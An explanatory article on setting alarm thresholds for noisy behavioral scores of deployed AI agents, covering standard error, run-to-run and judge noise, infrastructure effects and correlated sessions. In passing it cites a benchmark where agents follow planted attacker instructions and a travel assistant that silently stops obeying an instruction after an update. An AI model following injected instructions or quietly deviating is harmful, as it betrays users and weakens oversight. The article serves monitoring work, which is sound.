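# Setting alarm thresholds on noisy behavioral metrics for deployed AI agents

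## What is an alarm on an agent's behavior?

An alarm on an agent's behavior is a rule that notifies a person or halts a system when a number summarizing an AI agent's behavior crosses a set value. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, with access to tools such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. A deployed agent is one that does this for real users. A session is one run, from the user's request to the agent's last action.

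In late 2025 most deployed agents were fairly modest. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gathered data from agent developers and found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and 70% rely on prompting an off-the-shelf model, which means many operators depend on a component that somebody else can change.

Google Cloud's *Configure quality alerts*, the instructions for setting up alerts on its agent platform, defines "quality drift" as a visible decline in an agent's performance over time, and notes that it can happen while the underlying model stays the same, because users behave differently or the data shift. The statistician Yao Xie adds that the documents an agent searches may be replaced, its tools may change, or hostile users may turn up. Tests before release cannot cover all of these changes. *Challenges to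 the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, points out that such tests mostly run in controlled settings, and that an agent may give different results when a user asks for exactly the same task twice. This variation makes alarms hard to set, because the metrics move even when nothing is wrong.

### From sessions to a score

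*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives a general recipe in which the operator computes one number for each completed interaction, measuring a property such as reliability or safety, and the alarm works on the stream of those numbers. In the simplest case the number is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the average over a day is the pass rate. The documentation of Databricks, a data-platform company, includes a short database query that computes this rate from a grader's yes-or-no verdicts. A number like this, which summarizes how the agent behaves over many sessions, is a behavioral score. There are four common kinds.

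A probe set is a fixed collection of test tasks that the operator runs repeatedly against the deployed agent. Because the operator wrote the tasks, they usually know the right outcome, and the score is ready as soon as the run ends. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells this as "on-demand" evaluation. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026), developers can build it into the automated checks that run whenever they change their software. Because the tasks stay the same, the operator can compare scores from week to week. A probe set doesn't measure how the agent handles requests unlike those tasks.

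Judge grades come from a second language model, the judge, which reads the record of a live session and grades it according to written instructions. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, a product announcement from December 2025, the operator picks the judge model, writes its instructions, defines the scale, and decides whether it grades whole sessions, single exchanges or individual tool calls. The grades appear on a dashboard as the judge produces them, so the wait is short. Because grading costs money, operators often grade only a sample. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a setting for the percentage of traffic to score, and AWS offers a similar sampling rule. A judge grade measures the judge's opinion of the session, which may differ from what happened to the user.

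Ordinary software can measure the rate of flagged actions without a grader, by counting events that a rule forbids or treats as suspicious. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives two examples of such events in its January 2026 framework for agents: an attempt at unauthorized access, and too many repeated calls to one tool within a set time. The rate covers only actions that someone thought to write a rule for. AWS's announcement describes a rule that lets an agent issue refunds only if it has the right role and the amount is under 200 dollars. The software checks each refund before it goes through, so the count of refused refunds is available immediately.

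The last kind is indirect. Operators can use existing logs to track which tools the agent picks, how many rounds of reasoning it needs, how much text it generates, and how often a human has to take over. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a rising rate of human takeovers as an early warning that the agent's abilities are degrading, and unexpected cost increases as a frequent sign that the agent has become wordy or is stuck retrying. These signs show that something has changed, but not necessarily for the worse, since a jump in takeovers might only mean that customers have started to bring harder problems.

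Monitoring relies on substitutes because it may take weeks to learn whether a refund was correct or a software fix held up. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that correct labels after deployment are often delayed, expensive or missing. Human reviewers can fill part of the gap, and Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the agents they studied depend primarily on human evaluation. But human evaluation is slower than a judge and hard to extend to every session.

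### The parts of an alarm

Take an agent that handles 200 sessions a day. A judge marks each session pass or fail, and in normal times 90% pass.

The **baseline** is the level and spread of the score while the agent is behaving normally, here 90% with some day-to-day variation. The **window** is the period, or the number of sessions, over which the operator computes one value of the score, here one day. The **threshold** is the value the score must cross to raise an alarm. Say the operator picks 85%, so any day with a score below that raises an alarm.

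**Drift** is a lasting change in the agent's behavior, sudden or gradual, as opposed to chance movement in its score. For example, the agent has drifted if a model update lowers its true pass rate to 80% and the rate stays there. An unchanged agent can also set off the alarm by chance, such as when 168 sessions pass on a Tuesday instead of the typical 180 and the dashboard shows 84%. The operator sees only the measured rate, not the true one, so each check can end in four ways.

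| | Behavior has not changed | Behavior has changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | False alarm | Correct detection |
| **No alarm** | Correct silence | Miss |

A false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation, and people who get many false alarms respond less well to the next alarm. A miss leaves a worse agent running, but because the check repeats every day, a later check often catches a change that an earlier one missed. Suppose the true rate drops to 86% on Monday morning and the next three daily scores are 87%, 86% and 84%. The operator misses the change on Monday and Tuesday and catches it when Wednesday's score comes in. The **detection delay**, the time or number of sessions between the real change and the alarm, is three days or 600 sessions. On average, a delay this long would mean about 24 more failed sessions than if the rate had not dropped.

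Xie writes the same thing in symbols, and they are worth having because most of the statistical literature uses them. Let $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ be the scores as they come in. The alarm time is

$$\tau = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\},$$

that is, the first moment $t$ at which some statistic $W_t$, computed from the scores so far, exceeds the threshold $b$. In the example $W_t$ is the gap between 90% and the latest day's pass rate, and $b$ is five points. Before an unknown moment $\kappa$ the scores follow one probability distribution, $F_0$, which is the baseline; after it they follow another, $F_1$. An alarm before $\kappa$ is false. After $\kappa$, the delay is the distance from $\kappa$ to $\tau$. The operator chooses $b$ so that false alarms under $F_0$ are acceptably rare, then tries to keep the delay short.

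These two aims conflict. With a threshold of 88%, the operator would probably have caught Monday's slip on Monday, but would also get many alarms in weeks when the agent was fine. A threshold of 80% would cause almost no false alarms, but an agent stuck at 86% could go undetected for months. To choose a threshold well, the operator has to know how much the score varies by chance.

### Standard error

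Treat each session as a coin that lands on "pass" with probability $p$. A single session, scored 1 or 0, has variance $p(1-p)$. If the sessions are independent of each other, averaging $n$ of them divides the variance by $n$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate it estimates:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the example agent, $p$ is 0.9 and $n$ is 200, so the standard deviation of the daily score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 200} \approx 0.021$, or 2.1 percentage points. When nothing is wrong, the score lands between 88% and 92% on about seven days in ten and between 86% and 94% on about nineteen in twenty. A score of 87% on one day is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong.

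The standard error of the score shrinks as the window gets longer. Half an hour of this agent's traffic is about four sessions, which gives a standard error of 15 points. Over eight hours, or about 67 sessions, it is 3.7 points, and over a week of 1,400 sessions it is 0.8. Because the standard error falls with the square root of $n$, halving it takes four times as many sessions. Only graded sessions count toward $n$, so an agent with 2,000 sessions a day and a judge that samples one in ten has the same 2.1-point error as the agent in the example.

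The formula assumes that sessions are independent and that each has the same chance of passing. Real traffic breaks both assumptions, often in ways that make the score vary more than the formula predicts, so 2.1 points is only a first estimate of the noise in the example agent's score.

### A fixed drop, or a departure from the baseline

Published guidance on where to put the threshold follows two instincts.

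One way to define an alarm is to set a fixed threshold. Google Cloud's sample configuration raises an alarm when average task success falls below 80% over 30 minutes, and a second sample uses a threshold of 0.7 over an hour. Databricks shows an alert for when the overall pass rate over a day is below 80%. The AWS announcement gives the example of "politeness scores dropping by more than 10 percent over an 8-hour period".

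Anyone can read rules like these, and an auditor can check afterwards whether the alarm should have gone off. A team can write one on the first day, before it has any past data. The number can represent something the business cares about, such as a level of service it has promised to customers. The wording needs care because, for the example agent, a drop of 10 percent means a fall to 81%, while a drop of 10 percentage points means a fall to 80%.

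A fixed threshold does not account for the amount of data behind the score. For the example agent, 80% is almost five standard errors below normal when the window is a day. A half-hour window has about four sessions, so a single failure lowers the score to 75%, below the threshold. These are sample settings, and Google presumably had busier agents in mind, but the rule does not adjust when an operator copies it to an agent with fewer sessions.

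The other approach is to establish the score's normal level and raise an alarm when the score departs from it by more than chance would explain. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises operators to collect early production data over a representative period and measure its normal variation, including seasonal patterns. It then recommends control charts (plots of a score with limits drawn around its normal range), change-point detection or trend analysis to detect when performance "deviates significantly from established baseline trends". In the example, a margin of three standard errors would put the threshold at about 83.6% for a daily window and 87.6% for a weekly one.

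AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* is more specific about agents. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent, on measures such as task completion, tool selection and the rate at which the agent hands work to humans. Amazon's monitoring service then uses machine learning to fit a band around each measure and raises an alarm when the measure leaves the band. The guide recommends bands because static thresholds "catch obvious breakages" but miss gradual shifts that never cross a fixed line. It also advises against freezing the baseline at launch, since normal behavior changes as an agent matures. It recommends rolling updates every week for agents still under development and every month or longer for stable ones, but gives no measurements to support these periods. One weakness of weekly updates is that a slow enough decline becomes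 part of the baseline.

Some evidence suggests that the second approach is quicker. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites 2025 work by Shukla in which monitors with an adaptive baseline detected four kinds of anomaly, including goal drift and cost spikes, faster than static thresholds did. Speed alone is weak evidence that a detector is better, because any detector gets faster if its owner accepts more false alarms. A statistically clear change can also be unimportant. With 20,000 graded sessions a day, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 89% is easy to distinguish from noise. A fixed threshold is better for deciding whether a fall that size needs an urgent response.

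Several guides include both threshold alerts and alerts on unusual behavior or trends. IMDA lists threshold-based alerts and anomaly detection as options. *Statement 37*, part of the Australian government's guidance on AI, tells agencies to define thresholds and "out-of-pattern behaviour" for each level of alert. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* recommends alerts on threshold violations and on persistent negative trends rather than one-off dips. None of the three explains how to pick the numbers.

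Many organizations would struggle with the statistical half of that advice. In a survey reported in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), nearly half of security professionals called their organization not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for normal agent behavior, while about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective. Self-ratings are weak evidence, and the survey comes from Abnormal AI, a security company with an interest in the subject. But participants in the NIST workshops also asked for baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and Rao and colleagues list both as gaps. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioner writing, lists a principled way to balance sensitivity against false alarms among the field's open problems.

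## How much does a score move when nothing has changed?

The 2.1-point standard error for the example agent comes from treating each session as a coin toss, which doesn't explain why the score varies. The score on a given day depends on which requests users bring, chance differences in how the agent handles them, the judge's grading, and the servers and tools the agent relies on. An operator who knows which of these adds the most noise can often reduce it cheaply, whereas guessing may mean paying for repeated tests that barely help.

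### Tasks and runs

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts. Write $A(x, \epsilon)$ for the agent's result on task $x$, where $\epsilon$ stands for everything random about that particular run. Then

$$\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term, the data variance, is large when some tasks are much harder for the agent than others, because the score then depends on which tasks come up. The second, the prediction variance or run-to-run noise, is how much the result varies when the same agent repeats the same task, averaged over all tasks. For pass/fail grades, let $p_i$ be the chance that the agent passes task $i$, and $p$ the average of these chances over $N$ tasks. The data variance is then $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - p)^2$, the prediction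 variance is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, and they add up to $p(1-p)$, the variance in the standard-error formula.

An agent can reach a 90% pass rate in different ways. If it has a 90% chance of passing every request, all of the variance is prediction variance, or run-to-run noise. If it always passes nine requests in ten and always fails the tenth, all of the variance is data variance. If it always passes half of the requests and has an 80% chance on each of the rest, the data variance is 0.01 and the prediction variance is 0.08. The total variance is 0.09 in all three cases, so unequal difficulty doesn't change the 2.1-point figure as long as each day's requests are a fresh, independent draw.

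The split between data variance and run-to-run noise matters once the operator uses a probe set. The same tasks run every day, so only run-to-run noise moves the score. In the always-or-never case, where each task gets the same result on every run, the score would stay exactly the same until something changed.

Real agents fall between the extremes. Wang found that a U-shaped curve, the Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, fits the pass chances of benchmark questions well. A model nearly always passes many of the questions, nearly always fails many others, and passes the rest only some of the time. Under that curve, the total variance divides equally between tasks and runs, so each contributes 0.045 for the example agent. The score on a probe set of 200 tasks with a 90% pass rate would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.045/200}$, or 1.5 points, from one day to the next.

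### Repeating tasks and pairing them

Suppose an operator wants to know how well the agent does on requests in general and runs each of $N$ tasks $K$ times. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pred}}/K}{N}.$$

Repeating tasks reduces only the run-to-run part of the variance. With the equal split above, running 200 different tasks once each gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while running 40 tasks five times each gives 3.7. Even if the operator repeated those 40 tasks forever, the error would never fall below 3.4 points, because 40 tasks are a small sample of what users might ask. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for coding tasks with many equivalent versions: for a fixed number of runs, running the agent once on each version gives the lowest variance.

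An alarm, however, has to detect a change, and for that purpose an operator can let the tasks cancel out. If $A$ is the agent's score last week and $B$ its score today, then

$$\text{Var}[A - B] = \text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[B] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, B].$$

The covariance measures how far the two results rise and fall together from task to task. It is zero when last week's tasks are unrelated to today's, so the two variances add. In a paired comparison, where the tasks are the same, a hard task is usually hard both times, so the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy. Two days of the example agent's live traffic differ by chance with a standard error of 3.0 points. Two runs of one 200-task probe set differ with a standard error of 2.1 points, which falls to 1.1 if the operator runs every task four times on both occasions. Repeats help much more here than they did for measuring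 the agent's general level, because differences in task difficulty cancel out and only run-to-run noise remains.

Wang calculates the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. The right-hand column gives the smallest difference that would be significant at the usual 5% level.

| Comparison of two models | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
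|---|---|---|
| Different problems, one run each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Different problems, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same problems, one run each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same problems, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data part of the standard error between two models was typically less than half the size of the run-to-run part. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, it was about one sixth the size. A paired test on single runs of these two versions put the gap between them at 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence. Averaging each problem's score over five successive training checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. Comparing models on the same tasks cancels most of the variation in difficulty, so these ratios do not contradict the equal split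 for a single score.

The balance between data noise and run-to-run noise also depends on how randomly the models choose words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, more random word choice led to more run-to-run noise and less data noise, while the total stayed about the same. All of Wang's measurements come from tests with right and wrong answers, so it is unknown whether scores for politeness or rule compliance behave the same way.

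Live users do not bring the same requests twice, so pairing works only for probe sets and for saved requests that the operator replays.

### How much reruns disagree

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of run-to-run noise in agents. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the fix. It ran three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most probable token and so give the same answer every time. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 recorded attempts.

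Each combination was run ten times without changes, and the gap between its best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with the simpler scaffold, but single runs scored from 28.8% to 32.4%.

The coin-toss formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points for that agent on 500 fresh tasks, but the measured value was 1.0. The formula's figure is too high because every run used the same tasks. The ratio of the squared values puts run-to-run noise at roughly a quarter of this agent's total variance. With the other scaffold, the share was about half, close to what Wang's curve predicts. Ten runs give only rough estimates of these shares.

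Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the noise. Qwen3-32B, another of the models, still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with the larger scaffold, and with the smaller one its standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to servers processing many requests together, splitting the arithmetic across chips and rounding the results, since a tiny rounding difference can change which token ranks first. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average with the smaller scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

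A single token can matter this much because a model chooses each token based on all the text before it. Once two runs differ, every later choice starts from a different text. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, runs first differed at a median of token 5 at its normal temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, in attempts that run to thousands of tokens.

In one example, the task was to add a method to a class called Paginator in Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run planned to search for the class and the other planned to check the source code. Neither wording was a mistake, but the first run then guessed which file to look in and searched only there, while the second searched the whole directory. They got different search results and read different amounts of code. The first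 run inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the file, and the second completed the task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect such small early differences to have a larger effect as agents take on longer tasks, though they did not test this.

The noise is concentrated in tasks near the edge of the agent's ability. A task with a 50% pass chance contributes a variance of 0.25, and one with a 99% chance contributes 0.01. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a mid-range coding agent under identical conditions over 32 test points. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, yet the standard deviation of its overall score was only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Dropping the borderline tasks would make the score steadier, but a small loss of ability would probably show up in those tasks first.

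More recent models are noisy too. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, repeated a 400-case security test on two Google models through their ordinary commercial interfaces. Between runs with the same setup, 13.8% of the verdicts changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. They could get identical results from reruns of seven open-weight agents, but only by running the models on their own hardware, one request at a time. An operator who uses a model through a commercial interface usually cannot do this. Identical reruns also repeat a single random draw, so they cannot be used to measure how much results vary between draws.

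Their paper also contains a cheap way to measure the noise of a probe set. Run the set twice and count the share $I$ of tasks whose verdict changes. If tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of a single run's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{2N}}.$$

If 18 of 200 verdicts change, $I$ is 0.09 and the answer is 1.5 points. With more than two runs, Wang advises computing the variance within each task and averaging those variances. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the more obvious method of taking the spread of the overall scores gave an estimate with about 500 times the variance.

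### The judge

A judge may grade the same record differently if it grades it twice. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark of 258 tasks in which agents use tools on images, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this variation separately from the agent's own noise. They ran the full test three times for two agents and had the judge grade a fixed set of records three times.

| Agent | Standard deviation, three full reruns | Standard deviation, three gradings of the same records |
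|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| KIMI 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

A full rerun includes a fresh round of grading, so the middle column should be larger. For KIMI 2.6 it is smaller, most likely by chance, since a standard deviation from three runs can easily be off by a factor of two. The table supports only the rough conclusion that one judge can add about as much noise as the agent does.

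A panel of judges adds less variance. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) graded with three judge models together and found that collecting new answers from the tested model produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading the old ones. It therefore recommends spending the budget on more answers and leaving the panel unchanged, but warns that the ratio probably depends on the size of the panel and how detailed the grading instructions are.

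Regrading an identical record may understate how much a judge's scores vary. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven judge models 98 proposed agent actions to approve or block, and shuffled the order of the evidence without changing its wording. Six of the judges changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh on 7%. When the order stayed the same, no judge changed its decision on more than four actions. Approving actions in advance is a different task from grading finished sessions, but an operator whose logs list tool results in varying order should still test the judge on shuffled copies before trusting a low regrading error.

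None of this adds to the example agent's 2.1 points as long as the judge's errors are independent from one session to the next. Each grade is still a pass or a fail with some overall probability $p$ of passing, and the variance $p(1-p)$ already includes every source of randomness in the grade. Switching to a different judge model, however, can cause a lasting shift in the score that looks exactly like drift. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the same Claude 4.5 Opus records scored 48.8% with one judge and 58.5% with another.

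### The infrastructure

Agents run programs, install packages and wait for other services, so the machines they work on can affect whether they succeed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out through the command line. The company ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap.

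Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest resource limit, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest limit, a gap too large to explain by chance.

Up to three times the recommended resources, the success rate stayed within the noise, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the agent use methods that were impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with generous limits, but under tight ones the machine runs out of memory before the agent starts writing its solution.

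Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The company also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure this. An operator who uses hourly windows should check for this pattern, since a regular afternoon slowdown would set off a false alarm every day.

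A constant memory limit does not make an alarm less reliable, because it lowers the baseline and today's score by the same amount. But when someone changes the limit or a shared service slows down, the score moves for many sessions at once, and grading more sessions from the same period does not average the movement away. The most direct remedy is to give agents enough spare resources. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Anthropic's method to reset the resources for version 4.0, gave every task a time limit of eight hours, and reported fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

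Operators should also count infrastructure failures separately from the agent's own failures. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model server rejected every request because of a formatting mismatch. The benchmark recorded an attack success rate of 0%, which is a perfect security score, even though the agent never ran. A rate of flagged actions has the same weakness, because an agent that is down produces no flags. Bounite and Iklassov add a third verdict, "inconclusive", and report its share next to the score.

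When a probe set uses simulated users, their errors can also be counted as the agent's unless the conversations are checked. In *EVA-Bench*, a test of voice agents, a second AI system plays the caller. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) had to regenerate 12.0% of the conversations across four agents because the simulated caller had made an error, usually by straying from its assigned behavior.

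### Sessions that vary together

Chance errors tend to cancel out when sessions are independent, but not when their failures share a cause. A customer with an unusual account may open five sessions in a day, all of which fail. A payment service may go down for an hour and make every refund request fail during that time.

Bounite and Iklassov measured the effect of one such shared cause. Their security test counts how often an agent follows an attacker's planted instruction and calls the attacker's tool. The order of each tool list in the benchmark depends on the hash seed, a random number that Python picks when a program starts. Some agents favor whichever tool comes first, so the order affects the outcome. Because a single seed fixes the order in all 400 cases, the cases are not independent.

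The attack success rate varied more from seed to seed than it would if each case varied independently. Averaged over seven agents, the variance was 1.7 times the prediction for independent cases, a ratio that such cases produced in only 1.6% of simulations. When each case had its own random order, the ratio dropped to 0.9, about what chance allows. The total amount of shuffling was similar in both setups, so the extra variance came from the cases sharing one shuffle.

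Survey statisticians have long dealt with the same problem, because people in one household or village tend to give similar answers. Suppose the $n$ sessions fall into groups of $m$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two sessions in the same group. This is the intraclass correlation, which *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses for repeated agent runs and describes as the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups. If one session has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum over a group has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$: the first term counts each session alone, and the second adds the covariance of every pair. Averaging over all the groups gives

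$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} \times \big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracket is the design effect. The standard error grows with its square root, and dividing $n$ by it gives the number of independent sessions that would carry the same information. For the example agent, with made-up but plausible correlations:

| What the sessions share | $m$ | $\rho$ | Design effect | Standard error | Equivalent independent sessions |
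|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | – | 1.0 | 2.1 points | 200 |
| A user with 5 sessions a day | 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 points | 143 |
| A user with 5 sessions a day | 5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 points | 91 |
| A company with 20 sessions a day | 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 points | 69 |
| The conditions of the day | 200 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 3.7 points | 67 |

In the third row, 40 users with five sessions each provide only as much information as 91 independent sessions. An alarm at 85% is 2.4 standard errors below the normal score according to the simple formula, but only 1.6 after accounting for the correlation between sessions from the same user.

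The correlation of 0.01 in the last row is small, but it has a large effect because it applies to every pair of sessions in the day. It corresponds to an underlying pass rate that varies by about 3 points from day to day around a stable long-run average, as the mix of requests or the speed of a service changes. More traffic cannot remove this variation. Even with 20,000 sessions a day, the standard error would be 3.0 points, rather than the 0.2 points it would be if sessions were independent. Only collecting data over more days would reduce it.

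*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) found the same limit in public rankings of AI models. The variation from each source, such as tasks or scaffolds, shrinks only when a benchmark includes more tasks or more scaffolds respectively. Most of the benchmarks in the study tested models with only two or three scaffolds, and adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

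When groups differ in size, the score is noisier than the average group size suggests. The right value for $m$ is then $\sum m_j^2 / \sum m_j$, where $m_j$ is the size of group $j$. If 100 users have one session each and a single company has another 100, the average group has about two sessions, but $m$ is 50.5. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 6. An operator with one dominant customer would benefit from tracking that customer's score separately.

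Evaluations of language models often skip this correction. Evan Miller proposed a version of it in 2024, which Wang calls potentially impactful but leaves out of the analysis.

An operator with some history can estimate the noise without knowing $\rho$ or listing every shared cause, by computing the variance of the daily scores from a period when the agent was behaving normally. Dividing that variance by $p(1-p)/n$ shows how many times larger it is than it would be if the scored interactions were independent. If the example agent's daily scores have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, the ratio is about 2.1, and 3.1 is the figure to use. AWS recommends a baseline period of two to four weeks, which leaves the estimated standard deviation uncertain by roughly 20% at two weeks and 14% at four. Any weekly pattern or real drift during those weeks also inflates the estimate.

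When the operator controls them, shared conditions can help just as shared tasks do. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defense that repeats the user's request to the agent after every tool result. With one hash seed, it seemed to lower the attack success rate against a small Llama model by 4.5 points, and with another by only 1.8. They then ran the agent with and without the defense under the same eight sets of tool orders. The rate fell under all eight, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and 4.8 on average. An operator who suspects that an update has made the agent worse can likewise run the old and new versions on the same tasks, at the same hour, on the same machines and with the same judge.

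## Can a fixed drop tell drift from noise?

A fixed-drop rule raises an alarm when the score falls a set number of points below its baseline. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, gives the usual advice to track quality scores and flag them when they degrade "beyond a defined threshold". In its example, a travel assistant has for months followed an instruction to recommend nonstop flights first. After a quiet model update, it sometimes ignores the instruction, and nobody identifies the pattern for weeks. A fault like this might lower a pass rate by only a few points. Whether a fixed drop can detect it depends on how many sessions the score covers.

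### How often the rule gives a false alarm

Suppose the operator of the example agent sets the alarm at a drop of five points or more, so that any daily score of 85% or lower sets it off. With 200 sessions, that means at least 30 failures on a day that would normally have about 20. If the agent has not changed and the sessions are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a false alarm is

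$$\sum_{k=30}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{200-k} \approx 0.016.$$

The chance of a false alarm is 1.6% per check, or about six false alarms a year with daily checks. With 50 sessions, the alarm goes off at eight failures, compared with an average of five, and the chance of a false alarm rises to 12%. With 1,000 sessions, it goes off at 150 failures, compared with an average of 100, and the chance is below one in a million.

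A normal approximation gives a quick estimate without software. Five points is 2.4 times the 2.1-point standard error, and about 0.9% of a normal curve's area lies beyond that distance. This estimate is too low, partly because a day at exactly 85% also counts as an alarm. At this sample size, changing the rule to "below 85%" would lower the exact figure from 1.6% to 1.0%.

A five-point drop is weaker evidence of drift when the agent's baseline pass rate is lower. At a baseline of 58%, the variance of one session is 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.244, compared with 0.09 at 90%, so the standard error is about 1.6 times as large. A drop of five points or more occurs by chance in 24% of checks with 50 sessions, 9% with 200, and 0.08% with 1,000. An operator who copies a five-point rule from a reliable customer-service agent to a coding agent that fails two tasks in five should expect several times as many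 false alarms.

All of these figures assume independent sessions, and the figure for the largest sample depends on that assumption the most. If shared conditions on a given day give every pair of sessions a correlation of 0.01, the standard error with 1,000 sessions is 3.1 points instead of 0.9. The chance of a false alarm is then about 6% instead of one in a million. With 200 sessions, it is about 9%.

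### Why the rule misses half the drops it is set to catch

If the true rate falls from 90% to 85%, a five-point alarm threshold will miss the drop on about half of daily checks, because the daily scores scatter roughly evenly above and below 85%. Running more sessions brings the scores closer to 85%, but about half still land above it. The table gives the chance that one check raises an alarm under the five-point rule.

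| True pass rate | 50 sessions | 200 sessions | 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 12% | 1.6% | under 0.0001% |
| 88% | 25% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 85% | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| 83% | 63% | 80% | 96% |
| 80% | 81% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The entries for 85% are not exactly half because the number of failures must be a whole number. With 200 sessions, the true rate must fall by about seven points before a single check has an 80% chance of detecting the drop. This chance is the check's power, and the operator can calculate it only after specifying the size of the drop.

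To catch a five-point drop more often, the operator has to set the threshold closer to the baseline. With 200 sessions and a threshold of 87%, one check catches a fall to 85% about 81% of the time, but it also raises a false alarm on 10% of normal days. With 1,000 sessions, normal and degraded scores overlap less, so the same threshold would catch the drop more often and raise fewer false alarms.

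Detecting small changes takes a lot of data, even in controlled tests. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference requires nine full runs of each agent, or 4,500 attempts per agent on their 500-task benchmark. They warn that a rise from 31% to 33% between single runs could be luck, and the same is true of a fall.

### The baseline is also an estimate

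So far the baseline has been exactly 90%. In practice somebody measured it from a finite number of sessions, $m$, and that measurement has its own error. If today's score comes from $n$ separate sessions and nothing has changed, the standard error of the gap between the two is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}.$$

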